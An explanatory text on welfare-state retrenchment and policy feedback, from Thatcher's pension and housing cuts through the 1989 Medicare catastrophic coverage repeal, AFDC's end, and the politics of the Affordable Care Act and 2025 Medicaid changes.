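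The popularity of the NHS only partly explains why Thatcher's government kept it. Private insurance was expensive, and its average premium rose 61 percent between 1981 and 1983, while retail prices rose 14 percent. A government trying to save money therefore had good reason to keep the public system, whatever voters thought. It would also have struggled to let the NHS decline unnoticed, because patients would have seen care get worse long before a private alternative was ready.

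The government could start with a benefit when it cut council housing, the homes that local authorities own and rent out. About 30 percent of British households lived in public housing when Thatcher took office, and in 1979, 85 percent of voters favored selling these homes to their tenants. The Housing Act of 1980 gave tenants of at least three years the right to buy their homes at discounts of up to half the market value, and later laws raised the maximum discount. Almost 1.5 million homes, a fifth of the stock, were sold in about a decade. The opposition Labour Party promised in 1983 to end the discounts, lost the election heavily and dropped the policy.

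Selling council homes to their tenants made harsher changes possible. The government cut its subsidies to council housing, and rents rose by about 40 percent in real terms between 1979 and 1984. Better-off tenants, who might have led the protests, were buying their homes instead. Future tenants lost most, because there would be fewer council homes to rent, but nobody could identify or organize them in advance. The sales had divided council tenants and created a constituency of new homeowners who had good reason to oppose a reversal.

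### Two cuts to British pensions

Every British pensioner who had paid enough contributions received a flat-rate Basic Pension. Since the 1970s the government had raised it each year in line with prices or average earnings, whichever grew faster. A 1980 law tied it to prices alone. Ministers could truthfully say that the pension kept its purchasing power, but it would now fall behind wages. If real earnings grow at a rate g, then after t years the pension's value relative to earnings is

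1 / (1 + g)^t

times what it was at the start. With growth of 2 percent a year, the pension loses only about 2 percent of its relative value in the first year but more than half in forty years. By 1988 a married pensioner received £65.90 a week instead of £79.90, and the government was saving £4 billion a year. The change provoked little protest. Britain had no organization like AARP to explain to pensioners what an indexation formula would do to them.

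The State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) added a second pension based on a worker's past wages. Parliament approved it in 1975 with support from both main parties, and it began in 1978. In June 1985 the government proposed to abolish it. Men under 40 and women under 35 would have lost all their rights under the scheme and had to save in private pensions instead.

The government had expected objections from Labour and the unions, but not from employers and insurance companies. Employers would have had to pay into the new private pensions while still contributing to the state system, which the *Financial Times* estimated would cost them an extra £1.5 to £2 billion a year. Insurers did not want customers with low and irregular earnings. By December the government had withdrawn the plan.

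Many people saw the Social Security Act of 1986 as a retreat because it kept Britain's State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) instead of abolishing it. But the Act reduced the scheme's future benefits, with the cuts taking effect gradually for people retiring after 2000. Projected spending on SERPS in 2021 fell from £16.4 billion to £7.1 billion. The government also paid people to leave the scheme, adding 2 percent of earnings to the National Insurance rebate for those who newly opted for a private pension. Four million people had taken out personal pensions by the end of 1990.

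SERPS was vulnerable mainly because it was new. By 1986 it had been collecting contributions for only eight years, and the first full pensions were not due until 1998. John Major, then a junior minister, told Parliament that "every year of delay leaves people clocking up expensive rights". Social Security, by contrast, already had tens of millions of recipients, so privatizing it would have raised the double-payment problem immediately. British workers were also used to choosing between SERPS and an employer's pension, so a larger subsidy for leaving did not look like a new system.

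Pierson attributes the different outcomes to these features of the programs. He also considers the alternative that a British prime minister can pass laws more easily than an American president. He replies that voters can more easily blame a government when power is concentrated, and that Thatcher retreated on health and on her first SERPS plan despite her majority. Those retreats show that a majority was not enough, but it may still have been necessary. The two countries differ in both their constitutions and their pensions, so comparing them cannot fully separate the two explanations. Comparisons within Britain are more convincing, because the same government with the same majority cut SERPS and left the NHS largely alone.

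### Spending and public opinion

Neither Reagan's nor Thatcher's government reduced total social spending in real terms. Pierson's figures cover the start and end of each government, but for the United States they include only federal spending.

| Social spending | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| United States, share of GDP | 11.9% (1980) | 11.1% (1988) |
| United States, real spending (1978 = 100) | 109.2 | 127.0 |
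| Britain, share of GDP | 24.1% (1978) | 23.0% (1990) |
| Britain, real spending (1978 = 100) | 100.0 | 122.4 |

Real spending rose by about 16 percent under Reagan and 22 percent under Thatcher, while its share of the economy fell by about one percentage point in each country. These totals are a crude measure because unemployment and aging raise spending even when each person receives less, and because many of the cuts had yet to take effect. In Britain the share of social security spending that went to means-tested benefits rose from 15 percent in 1980–81 to 24 percent in 1990–91.

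Public opinion moved against both leaders. Pierson (1996) reports in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* that support for social programs had declined modestly before they took office and recovered as soon as serious cuts seemed likely. In the United States the recovery began in 1982, just after the first round of cuts. Support for means-tested programs stayed well below support for programs that served the middle class, but the two fell and rose in the same pattern.

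A thermostatic public would have behaved in much the same way with or without organized beneficiaries. The parallel movement also fits Wlezien's finding that Americans respond more reliably to social spending as a whole than to single programs. But the thermostatic explanation fits imperfectly, because real spending was rising when people began to ask for more. They may have been reacting to the cuts they heard about rather than to total spending, or to a recession that made more families need help.

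Public opinion can explain why the American campaign against poverty programs stalled, and it helps explain what happened to disability insurance. Congress had started to restore food stamp benefits by 1985, even though recipients were no better organized than in 1981. But a general shift in favor of social programs cannot explain why only some of them kept losing value. The public considered recipients of the Basic Pension deserving, yet after eight years it was worth nearly a fifth less than it would have been under the old formula.

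The two explanations are easier to reconcile if public opinion mainly restrains cuts that people can see. Most voters will notice and understand a proposal to charge for hospital care without a lobby's help. But they will not notice a change in how benefits are indexed unless somebody works out the consequences and publicizes them, which an organized constituency has the resources to do. Where a program had such a constituency, as Social Security did, even technical cuts became public fights. British pensioners had the public's sympathy but no comparable organization, and the government saved billions by changing how their pensions were indexed.

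### How much was really cut?

Pierson concluded that the welfare state was the most resilient part of the postwar economic order. Several scholars have since argued that he measured the wrong thing. In 2003 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme published data on replacement rates, the share of a worker's wage that a benefit replaces, for 18 countries between 1975 and 1995. After growing for decades, benefits for sickness, work injury and unemployment had begun to fall, and Britain was among the countries with the deepest cuts. A year later James Allan and Lyle Scruggs reported similar results for sickness and unemployment benefits. Both studies found that governments of the right cut more. If so, constituencies had not replaced the conflict between left and right as completely as Pierson supposed.

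Some of Pierson's evidence supports his critics. He records at least seventeen significant changes to British unemployment benefit by 1988, most of them unfavorable to recipients, and the end of the supplement that linked it to past earnings. The share of unemployed people who depended on means-tested aid rose from 52 percent to 74 percent in six years. He still rated the retrenchment of income support in Britain as low because he was judging income support programs as a group, and some of the others had grown.

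Pierson had already answered part of the objection. He agreed that spending totals could mislead, and he cited figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, showing that in twelve of twenty countries the replacement rate for unemployment benefits was higher in 1991 than its average in either the 1970s or the 1980s. The OECD's measure averages over several kinds of household and lengths of unemployment and ignores taxes, whereas Korpi and Palme calculated what a typical worker kept after tax, so the two measures can differ. For Britain, the critics make the stronger case on unemployment and sickness benefits. Their data do not refute Pierson's account of the NHS or his observation that cuts went deepest where recipients were few or unorganized.

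The political scientist Jacob Hacker pointed out in 2004 that a program can stay unchanged while the risks it was meant to cover grow, which he called policy drift. In the United States, employers insured a shrinking share of workers and replaced guaranteed pensions with savings accounts that rose and fell with the market. Family incomes became less stable. Public programs did not expand to fill the gaps, and Hacker argued that this was partly deliberate, since opponents who could not repeal a program could still block attempts to update it. The many veto points that protect American programs from abolition also make them hard to repair. Drift is also hard for a thermostatic public to correct, because spending does not fall and no politician announces a cut.

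Later research has questioned whether voters punish welfare cuts. Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger compared governments in OECD countries from 1980 to 2003 and found that voters did not generally punish them for cuts. Governments that had made large cuts lost votes mainly when the cuts became an issue in the election campaign. In 2011 Giger and Moira Nelson found that some parties, mostly liberal and religious ones, even gained votes after cutting welfare.

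Pierson's theory can explain the missing penalty. If governments attempt only the cuts they expect voters not to punish, the cuts that pass will seem electorally harmless, and the dangerous ones will have failed early, like the Social Security plan of 1981. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute with election results alone. The gains that Giger and Nelson found are harder for the theory to explain, since they suggest that some voters reward cuts to programs they think too generous. Parties with such voters have less reason to hide their cuts.

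## Medicare catastrophic coverage and other benefits repealed despite having recipients

Older Americans do not always defend the benefits Congress gives them. On July 1, 1988, President Reagan signed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, the largest expansion of Medicare since the program began. It insured more than 30 million elderly and disabled people against very large medical bills. Congress repealed it less than 18 months later, and the loudest demands for repeal came from the elderly.

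### What the law covered and who paid

Medicare set no limit on patients' share of their hospital and doctor bills. Otis Bowen, Reagan's health secretary, proposed capping that share at $2,000 a year, funded by a flat premium of $4.92 a month. Reagan insisted that the elderly bear the whole cost. Congress had not considered a major health bill for years, and legislators and lobbyists used this one to pursue many of their other goals. They added prescription drugs, mammograms and longer nursing home stays, according to an October 1989 *New York Times* report by Martin Tolchin, quoted at length in ACA Signups' *FLASHBACK* (2018). Congress left out long-term nursing care, which the elderly wanted most but which would have cost at least $20 billion a year.

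A flat premium could not pay for the enlarged bill. Every enrollee was to pay $4 a month in 1989, rising to $10.20 in 1993, and anyone who owed at least $150 in federal income tax would also pay a surtax:

surtax = 15% of income tax owed, up to $800 a year

Only the 40 percent of enrollees who paid federal income tax were subject to the surtax for catastrophic coverage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backed by White House, Senators Vow Not to Repeal Catastrophic Care Program*. The surtax was supposed to raise about two-thirds of the program's money, so a minority of enrollees would pay most of the cost. An enrollee who owed $150 in income tax would pay about $22 extra, and one who owed $5,333 or more would pay the maximum of $800.

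Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, note that even $800 was less than the new insurance was worth. But this mattered little to people who already had such insurance. In 1989 the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, cited an insurers' association as saying that at least 70 percent of the elderly had supplemental policies or other help with bills Medicare didn't pay. Some had policies from former employers, and these retirees would pay the most for the new law and gain the least from it.

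The timing made matters worse. The Social Security Administration's *Premiums in Effect for 1989* (1990) lists the order in which the benefits were to begin.

| Year | New benefit | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Almost unlimited hospital days after a first-day charge | $4 a month |
| 1990 | Yearly ceiling on doctor bills | First surtax payments, on 1989 income |
| 1991 | Prescription drugs in full | Monthly premium still rising |

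Only the hospital benefit was fully in force when Congress repealed the law, and few people needed it. Even before the law, Medicare covered most of the cost of the first 60 days in the hospital. Fewer than about 500,000 enrollees a year, or 1.5 percent, stayed longer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some* (1989).

### Sixteen months from celebration to revolt

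The bill passed the House by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11 in June 1988. AARP had lobbied for it harder than any other organization. Its legislative director, John Rother, later said that many people first heard of the law after it passed and "became aware of the price tag, without being aware of the benefits".

Protests began in the comfortable retirement communities of the South and West. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, a lobbying group chaired by Franklin Roosevelt's son James, sent fliers against a "Seniors-Only Income Tax Increase" that would cost "millions up to $1,600". The $1,600 was the maximum for a couple, and fewer than two million people would pay the top rate. Many older people came to believe that everyone would owe $800. Patashnik and Zelizer report that support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who would have paid no surtax and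 stood to gain the most.

Members of Congress met angry crowds in their districts. After one meeting, a protester jumped onto the hood of a car carrying Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, according to California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was ‘Catastrophic’*. In October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal the program. The Senate voted 99 to 0 to abolish the surtax but keep the long-term hospital benefit, and it rejected full repeal by nearly three to one. The House then voted 352 to 63 to insist on full repeal, and on November 22 the Senate agreed.

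The elderly still wanted medical benefits such as long-term care, and they still needed drug coverage. The thermostat model, in which the public often wants less of a policy after a large increase, therefore does not explain the repeal well. The 1989 repeal helped keep Congress from passing another drug benefit for years, as the National Journal's *Remember 'Catastrophic'* (2002) noted. When Congress passed one in 2003, it paid for most of it from general revenue instead of charging the elderly the full cost.

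### Losses, politicians and alternatives

In 2015, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three mechanisms of self-undermining feedback. A policy may impose losses that organized interests did not anticipate when it passed. Politicians may attack its costs to exploit voters' dislike of losses. Dissatisfied groups and experts may also develop replacements that once seemed impractical.

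Much of the revolt against catastrophic coverage arose because many of the people who would owe its surtax had not noticed it in the law. They were also unusually easy to organize, because Social Security and Medicare had given older Americans a shared interest and groups that could send Congress large amounts of mail. They now used both to oppose an addition to Medicare. The program also turned out to be more expensive than Congress had expected. Senator Lloyd Bentsen suggested cutting the surtax because it would raise more than the program needed, but the Congressional Budget Office then increased its estimate of the cost through 1993 from $31 billion to $48 billion.

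Few people had paid any surtax when Congress repealed it. Opponents were reacting to what they expected to pay, which many of them overestimated. This kind of feedback can begin before a policy has had much effect, and correcting people's estimates may come too late if they have already decided that the policy makes them worse off.

Politicians played a smaller part in the repeal than Jacobs and Weaver's second mechanism implies. The fliers appealed to fear of loss, but a lobbying group wrote them, and most members of Congress reacted to the protests instead of leading them. House Democratic leaders took no position, knowing that nearly 200 of their members were ready to scrap the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Total Repeal of Catastrophic Care Is Seen*. The mechanism fits the repeal better if "elites" include the leaders of interest groups.

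Patashnik has since studied such revolts as "policy backlash", meaning widely noticed resistance to a change or attempted change in policy. He finds that they usually combine real public anger with deliberate organizing. He examined 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 and found that backlash was largely confined to civil rights in the 1960s but later spread to many other subjects, including health care and trade.

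A growing menu of alternatives explains little about the 1989 repeal. Compromises were available, including the Senate's plan to keep only the hospital benefit, which the House rejected. Congress instead chose the oldest option, returning Medicare to what it had been in 1988. Going back was easy because most pensioners still had their private policies, although the General Accounting Office estimated that repeal would raise the premiums for those policies by 15.4 percent. Repeal also took away drug coverage and other benefits that many people needed, as Representative Henry Waxman pointed out in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* (1989).

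### The end of AFDC

Aid to Families with Dependent Children had existed for six decades when Congress abolished it in August 1996. About 12 million people, most of them children, were receiving payments. The House passed the replacement 328 to 101, the Senate passed it 78 to 21, and President Bill Clinton signed it. The new law gave states fixed grants, required many recipients to work, and generally limited their federally funded benefits to five years.

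Recipients were numerous enough that they might have formed a powerful constituency, but they were poor, seldom voted and had no organization comparable to AARP. Many other Americans thought recipients did not deserve help. The political scientist Martin Gilens traced much of this hostility to white Americans' belief that most recipients were Black and did not want to work. Inflation had also reduced the value of the benefits, so recipients had less to defend.

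Policy alternatives mattered little in 1989, but they did grow in number in the case of welfare. During the early 1990s most states obtained federal permission to experiment with work requirements and other new rules. When Republicans won control of Congress, they could draw on these experiments to design a replacement. Politicians also mattered more than they had in 1989. Clinton had campaigned in 1992 on a promise to "end welfare as we know it", and neither party wanted to be seen defending the old system.

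Medicaid served many of the same families as AFDC, but it survived a Republican attempt, in the same Congress that ended AFDC, to turn it into fixed grants. Medicaid paid hospitals and nursing homes, which had their own reasons to protect it, while AFDC paid only families. Medicaid also covered many elderly people in nursing homes. Recipients with little political influence can still keep a benefit if more powerful organizations depend on the same money.

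Some Democrats expected the 1996 welfare law to create a different kind of constituency. They argued that voters who no longer resented welfare would trust the party more, associate poverty less with race and support more generous help for the poor. Soss and Schram found in *A Public Transformed?* that this did not happen. They call welfare a "distant-visible" policy, meaning that most Americans heard a lot about it but had no direct experience of it. Their impressions came from politicians and the news, so new rules at the welfare office gave them little reason to change their minds.

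This finding also limits what we can infer about public opinion from a repeal. Congress removed a program that the public disliked, but the public's dislike of its recipients largely remained. Abolishing a program therefore may not end the dispute over it, and supporters who propose a tougher version may still fail to win public approval.

### Six monthly payments

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year, from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. It also extended the full credit to parents who had earned too little to qualify for all of it. From July to December the government paid half of the credit in monthly installments of up to $300 per child, reaching the families of about 60 million children. With help from other pandemic relief, child poverty fell to 5.2 percent in 2021 on the Census Bureau's broader measure, then rose to 12.4 percent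 in 2022.

The law ended the payments automatically, without a repeal vote. The House passed an extension, but Democrats needed all fifty of their senators, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it. Keeping the payments in 2021 therefore required assembling majorities in Congress, as repealing catastrophic coverage had in 1989. The many obstacles to legislation that protect older benefits work against a temporary program.

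In polls at the time, voters were roughly divided over whether to continue the child tax credit payments. That was weak support for a benefit that reached most families with children, and no protest on the scale of 1989 followed its end. The payments lasted only six months, so parents had little time to build their budgets around them. The loss was also less noticeable because families received the rest of the larger credit when they filed their taxes in 2022. After that, parents with sufficient earnings still got $2,000 per child. The poorest parents lost the most and were the least likely to have political influence.

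The payments' effect on recipients' politics is hard to measure because they reached nearly all families with children at once, leaving few similar families for comparison, and stopped before the next national election. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, give reasons to expect a small partisan effect. Voters would have to connect the benefit with the party that passed it, become attached to that party and then vote for it reliably. Many people do not know which benefits they receive, and party loyalties usually change slowly, so voters may support a popular payment without voting for the party that passed it.

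The ordinary child tax credit, which most parents already claimed on their tax returns, has survived under both parties, and the 2025 budget law raised it to $2,200. The part of the credit that did most for poor children had lasted a year, and the law did not bring back the monthly payments or give the full amount to the poorest families.

### Why passing a law does not secure it

Patashnik and Zelizer argue that political scientists have paid too little attention to what happens after a program becomes law. They cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, which implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade. The risk rises when a later Congress has a different party makeup from the one that created the program.

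Neither finding would have led anyone to expect the 1989 repeal. Democrats controlled both chambers when the law passed and when it was repealed, and Reagan's vice president, George H. W. Bush, had succeeded him. Patashnik and Zelizer also regard a narrow vote as a warning that a law may not last, but this law passed the House by more than four to one. The large majority showed only that the people who would pay for the law had not yet organized. If their protests had started a year earlier, Congress might have been forced to revise the bill.

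Program design explains these repeals better. Congress may spread a program's money so thinly that nobody will fight for it. For example, the Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate aid on about a dozen troubled cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible, but the total budget had not grown. Congress folded it into another grant program a few years later. Catastrophic coverage had a related weakness, because only a small minority of enrollees would need its main benefit in any year.

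Delaying benefits also puts a program at risk of repeal, although some programs survive it. Congress repaired Social Security in 1939 by starting pensions sooner and adding benefits. In 1989, with the estimated cost of catastrophic coverage rising and the elderly expected to pay all of it, legislators offered to repair the program mainly by removing benefits. This could reduce the number of angry taxpayers, but it gave nobody a new reason to defend the remaining benefits.

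Oberlander and Weaver (2015) argue in *Unraveling from Within?* that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough by itself to change a policy. People who suffer losses often have to wait for sympathetic politicians to take office, and a divided political system may leave a serious problem unsolved. The risk of repeal is greater when costs arrive soon after passage, organized groups prefer the previous arrangement, and beneficiaries are scattered. All three conditions were present in 1989, and Congress could also satisfy the protesters by restoring the system in place only a year earlier.

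Catastrophic coverage was easy to repeal because it was new and its costs were visible, but these reasons do not explain every case. AFDC was sixty years old, and the monthly child payments imposed no special tax on anyone. In all three cases, the people with the most to lose had no ally strong enough to save the benefit. The seriously ill pensioners who needed catastrophic coverage were few and hard to identify in advance. AARP had supported the law, but it could not persuade other pensioners that they might one day need the coverage too.

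## The Affordable Care Act from 2010 to 2026

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) started with some of the same weaknesses as catastrophic coverage. President Barack Obama signed it on March 23, 2010, but its largest benefits did not begin until 2014, and it imposed new taxes on high earners and a penalty on people without health insurance. No Republican in Congress voted for the final bill. House Republicans later held more than 50 votes to end the law, and after the 2016 election they had a president who would sign a repeal. The law survived and slowly became popular. In March 2026, 61 percent of Americans viewed it favorably, according to *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026) by KFF, a health research organization that has polled on the law since 2010.

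### Four parts and their timetable

| Part | What it does | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance rules | Parents can keep children on their plan until age 26; insurers cannot refuse sick people or charge them more | 2010 for young adults; 2014 for most sick adults |
| Medicaid expansion | Covers adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty line | January 2014, in states that chose it |
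| Marketplaces | People without coverage from an employer buy private plans, with tax credits that originally stopped at 400 percent of the poverty line | Enrollment in October 2013, coverage in January 2014 |
| Individual mandate | Most people must have insurance or pay a penalty | 2014; no penalty since 2019 |

Congress included the mandate, the least popular part of the law, to support one of the most popular parts, the requirement that insurers accept everyone at the same price. Without the mandate, healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy a policy, and premiums would rise for everyone else.

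In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the mandate but let each state decide whether to expand Medicaid. About half expanded it in January 2014, and others followed over the next decade. *Stable Condition* (Hopkins 2023) reports that the expansion covered 14.8 million additional people in 2019 and that the average marketplace subsidy in 2016 was worth just over $4,000.

### Popular parts, unpopular law

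For several years these benefits did little to improve the law's reputation. Surveys between 2010 and 2016 consistently found more opponents than supporters. Democrats lost 63 House seats in the 2010 elections. By one estimate that Hopkins cites, Democrats in Congress who had voted for the ACA did 8.5 percentage points worse than those who had not. In January 2015, a year after the main benefits began, KFF found that 40 percent of Americans viewed the law favorably and 46 percent unfavorably. That year, Oberlander and Weaver judged that the law's political foundations were still shaky.

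Yet in 2010, 67 percent of adults supported creating the marketplaces and 62 percent supported expanding Medicaid. In Penn LDI's interview *Lessons Learned from the Unpopularity of Obamacare*, Hopkins suggests that the law was so complicated that people came to identify it with its least popular elements. Many also lost track of what it did for them. KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024) reports that seven in ten adults knew in June 2010 that the law stopped insurers from refusing people because of their medical history. By February 2024 only 39 percent knew this, although two-thirds thought it very important to keep the rule.

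### The 2017 repeal attempt

While Obama was president, Republicans could vote for repeal knowing that he would veto it. After Donald Trump's election, their next bill might take effect, and they had not agreed on a replacement. The House leadership's American Health Care Act would have ended the mandate penalty, based subsidies mainly on age instead of income, phased out the extra federal money for the Medicaid expansion and capped federal Medicaid spending per person. In March 2017 the CBO, Congress's nonpartisan budget office, projected that the bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. House leaders withdrew it that month because they lacked the votes. Some conservatives thought it kept too much of the ACA, and some moderates objected to the loss of coverage.

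An amended version allowed states to waive some of the insurance rules. It passed by 217 to 213 on May 4, before the budget office had estimated its effects, PBS NewsHour (2017) reported. The estimate, released three weeks later, projected that 14 million more people would be uninsured in 2018 and 23 million more in 2026, according to HPM Matters' *CBO Report with Cost Estimates for H.R. 1628* (2017). The bill would also have cut $834 billion from Medicaid over ten years, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *CBO estimates impact of House-passed American Health Care Act*.

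The ACA itself had given several groups that opposed the bills a financial stake. Republican governors whose states had expanded Medicaid stood to lose federal money, and John Kasich of Ohio and Brian Sandoval of Nevada spoke out against the Senate's version. Hospitals expected more patients who could not pay. The main insurers' associations did not want to save the whole law, but they attacked an amendment that would have let companies sell plans outside the ACA's rules, because healthy customers would have left the regulated plans. Protesters crowded legislators' public meetings from February onward, and in June disabled activists staged sit-ins at the Capitol over the proposed Medicaid cuts.

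In July 2017, the Senate rejected three bills to repeal or replace parts of the Affordable Care Act in four days. Its own replacement for the law lost 43 to 57 on July 25, and a bill to repeal much of the law without replacing it lost 45 to 55 the next day, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Senate fails to pass 3rd ACA repeal legislation this week* (2017). The Republicans who voted against the replacement included moderates as well as conservatives such as Rand Paul and Mike Lee, according to Baker Donelson's *Senate Fails to Advance Health Care Reform Bill* (2017). Five of the seven Republicans who voted against the second bill came from states that had expanded Medicaid.

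The last attempt, "skinny repeal", would have ended the mandate but kept the Medicaid expansion and the subsidies. The budget office still expected 15 million more people to be uninsured the following year and premiums for individual policies to rise about 20 percent (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *US Senate votes down ACA repeal plan*, 2017). The proposal failed 49 to 51 early on July 28. The three Republicans who voted against it were Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, whose vote KFF Health News (2017) called decisive.

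If one of the three had voted the other way, the vice president could have broken the tie and the bill would have passed. Such a narrow margin is poor evidence that the law was secure. But the bill that came closest to passing was also the one that left most of the law's benefits in place. In December the Republicans' tax law reduced the mandate penalty to zero, starting in 2019. This finally removed a major part of the ACA, but one that gave nobody money or insurance. The marketplaces did not collapse without the penalty, partly because subsidies rise with premiums, which protects most customers from the increase.

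### What the benefits did to opinion

The ACA helped people in some states and income groups more than in others, so researchers could make comparisons that Social Security had never allowed. For *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler interviewed 1,200 adults in the fall of 2010 and followed up in 2012 and 2014. Two-thirds of the original group took part in 2014. Those who had gained insurance since 2010 had 2.7 times the odds of crediting the law with a greater effect on their access to care, compared with people insured in both years. Party loyalty did not significantly affect changes in this judgment.

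But gaining insurance had no significant effect on whether people supported the law as a whole, while party and trust in government did. The strongest predictor was whether people thought the law was good for the country, although this is close to asking whether they approved of it. People who remained uninsured became less favorable toward the law. Subsidy recipients were also more likely to come to think the law had raised their taxes. Jacobs and Mettler suggest this may be because they resented the penalty they would have paid without coverage.

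Other researchers compared the change in opinion in states that expanded Medicaid with the change over the same years in states that did not, so that national swings would cancel out. Hopkins and Parish, in *The Medicaid Expansion and Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*, analyzed surveys of more than 51,000 adults under 65 from 2010 to 2017. Expansion made low-income people 4.4 percentage points more favorable to the ACA, plus or minus about 3 points. High-income people in the same states showed no such effect, which makes it less likely that something else about those states caused the change.

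In *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, Sances and Clinton analyzed nearly 300,000 survey responses and found a smaller change. Medicaid expansion made people 1.5 points more positive about the ACA and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. The two estimates are compatible, since a 4.4-point gain among low-income adults would raise the overall average by about 1.5 points if they made up a third of all adults and only their views changed.

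Public insurance also appears to affect the views of people whose party opposes it. *Personal Experience and Public Opinion* (2017), by Amy Lerman and Katherine McCabe, uses a 2012 survey of almost 6,000 people aged 63 to 66, about half of them old enough for Medicare. People just over 65 were less willing to cut Medicare than people just under 65, and people with public insurance also viewed the ACA more favorably. The effects were concentrated among people who knew little about politics and were strongest among Republicans. Many Americans also retire at about 65, but the results held among people who had not retired. The findings apply less clearly to the marketplaces, because a private plan with a federal subsidy is harder to recognize as a government benefit than Medicare is.

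Some of the law's effects on opinion also cancelled each other out. *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks* (Campbell 2020) describes work by William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins that examined the law's components separately. People who bought marketplace plans were more positive about the law than people who stayed uninsured. People in their early sixties, whose premiums the law had capped, were also more positive. But marketplace customers whose local premiums jumped became less favorable. A national poll that shows no change may therefore hide one constituency that favors the law and another that opposes it.

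Campbell also thinks the ACA was badly suited to building a constituency. Pensioners can recognize each other and join the same organization, but the ACA's beneficiaries have little reason to think of themselves as a group. They include poor adults on Medicaid, self-employed people with marketplace plans and 24-year-olds on their parents' insurance. Partisanship also reduced the number of beneficiaries. In an experiment she cites, Republicans who needed insurance were less likely to sign up if they saw the government's website rather than a private company's. She adds that a few years may be too soon to judge, since people need time after gaining coverage to see their interests differently.

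### Why opinion rose when repeal became likely

By November 2018, 53 percent of Americans viewed the law favorably, 13 points more than in January 2015. People's experience of its benefits cannot explain most of that rise. The main benefits began in 2014 and had little effect on the national figures, and the estimated effect of expanding Medicaid is about a tenth of the rise.

Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, attribute the change to the threat of repeal, which they argue drew attention to the law and triggered the aversion to losses that Pierson had described. They extended the earlier panel to 2016 and 2018. On a nine-point scale of favorability, strong Republicans' ratings rose from about 3 before 2018 to about 4 that year, while strong Democrats' ratings, at about 6, rose less. Ratings rose about 0.65 points more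 among people with incomes under $35,000 than among people with higher incomes.

Support rose most among people who said the law had done nothing for their own access to care. By 2018 they were about as favorable as people who said it had helped them a great deal. Some may have realized late that the law's insurance rules protected them, or may have worried about relatives. But the pattern is also consistent with a public reaction against Trump and the Republicans, regardless of what people received from the ACA. The study measures threat only by whether an interview took place in 2018, so it cannot separate the effect of the repeal attempt from that of anything else that changed after 2016. One such change was the end of the mandate penalty, which may have made the law more acceptable, particularly to Republicans.

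Hopkins interprets the rise as thermostatic, according to Haselswerdt (2023) in a review of his book. In the Penn LDI interview he also stresses a preference for whatever arrangement already exists. The ACA was the disruption in 2010, but by 2017 repeal was. These explanations overlap with loss aversion, and all of them predict that opinion will improve when a popular benefit is in danger. They differ on who should change their minds and on what should happen afterward:

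- If people were responding to benefits they had received, support should have risen from 2014, mostly among recipients.
- If they feared a loss, the rise should have come with the threat and been larger among people with more at stake.
- If they were reacting thermostatically to a conservative government, people with and without a stake should have moved together, on other issues as well, and moved back once Democrats returned to power and enlarged the program.

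There is some evidence that fear of loss and a thermostatic reaction both contributed to the rise in support for the law. Sances and Clinton found that Medicaid expansion had a stronger effect on opinion after the 2016 election. This is consistent with fear of loss, since a general reaction against Trump should have affected expansion and non-expansion states equally. But the difference between the two groups of states was small compared with the national rise in support. Americans also became more liberal on subjects such as trade in 2017, which is consistent with a thermostatic reaction.

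The thermostatic model explains the later years less well. Repeal failed with the program hardly changed, so support should have fallen back afterward, and fallen further when Democrats enlarged the subsidies in 2021. But in KFF's polls, more people have viewed the law favorably than unfavorably since the summer of 2017. The public seems to have come to accept the law, though the end of the penalty may also have raised support, and a lawsuit still threatened to abolish the law until 2021.

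Favorability is also an imperfect measure of relative preference, since a person can like the ACA and still want no more of it. Haselswerdt adds that people's overall opinion of the law has little to do with their views of its policies. A more decisive study would ask the same people, before and after a threat, whether they wanted more or less of several policies, including some that were not threatened.

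### Medicaid in the 2025 budget law

When Republicans next controlled both Congress and the presidency, they did not propose to repeal the ACA. But the Congressional Budget Office estimated that their 2025 budget law would cut federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years and, as a whole, leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. The Medicaid cut was larger in dollars than the one in the 2017 House bill, although Medicaid had grown since then. The law passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214.

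The sponsors of the 2025 budget law avoided the most direct way to undo the Medicaid expansion, which was to cut the 90 percent share that the federal government pays to cover newly eligible adults. Some Republicans wanted this cut, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, warned could force at least 12 states to end their expansions. The final law kept the 90 percent rate and instead requires most adults in the expansion group to document 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, or to qualify for an exemption. States must apply the requirement by January 1, 2027, two months after the midterm elections, and check eligibility every six months. Many states tax hospitals and other providers to help pay their share of Medicaid. The law immediately barred states from creating or raising such taxes, but it waits until late 2027 to start lowering the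 limit on existing ones in expansion states.

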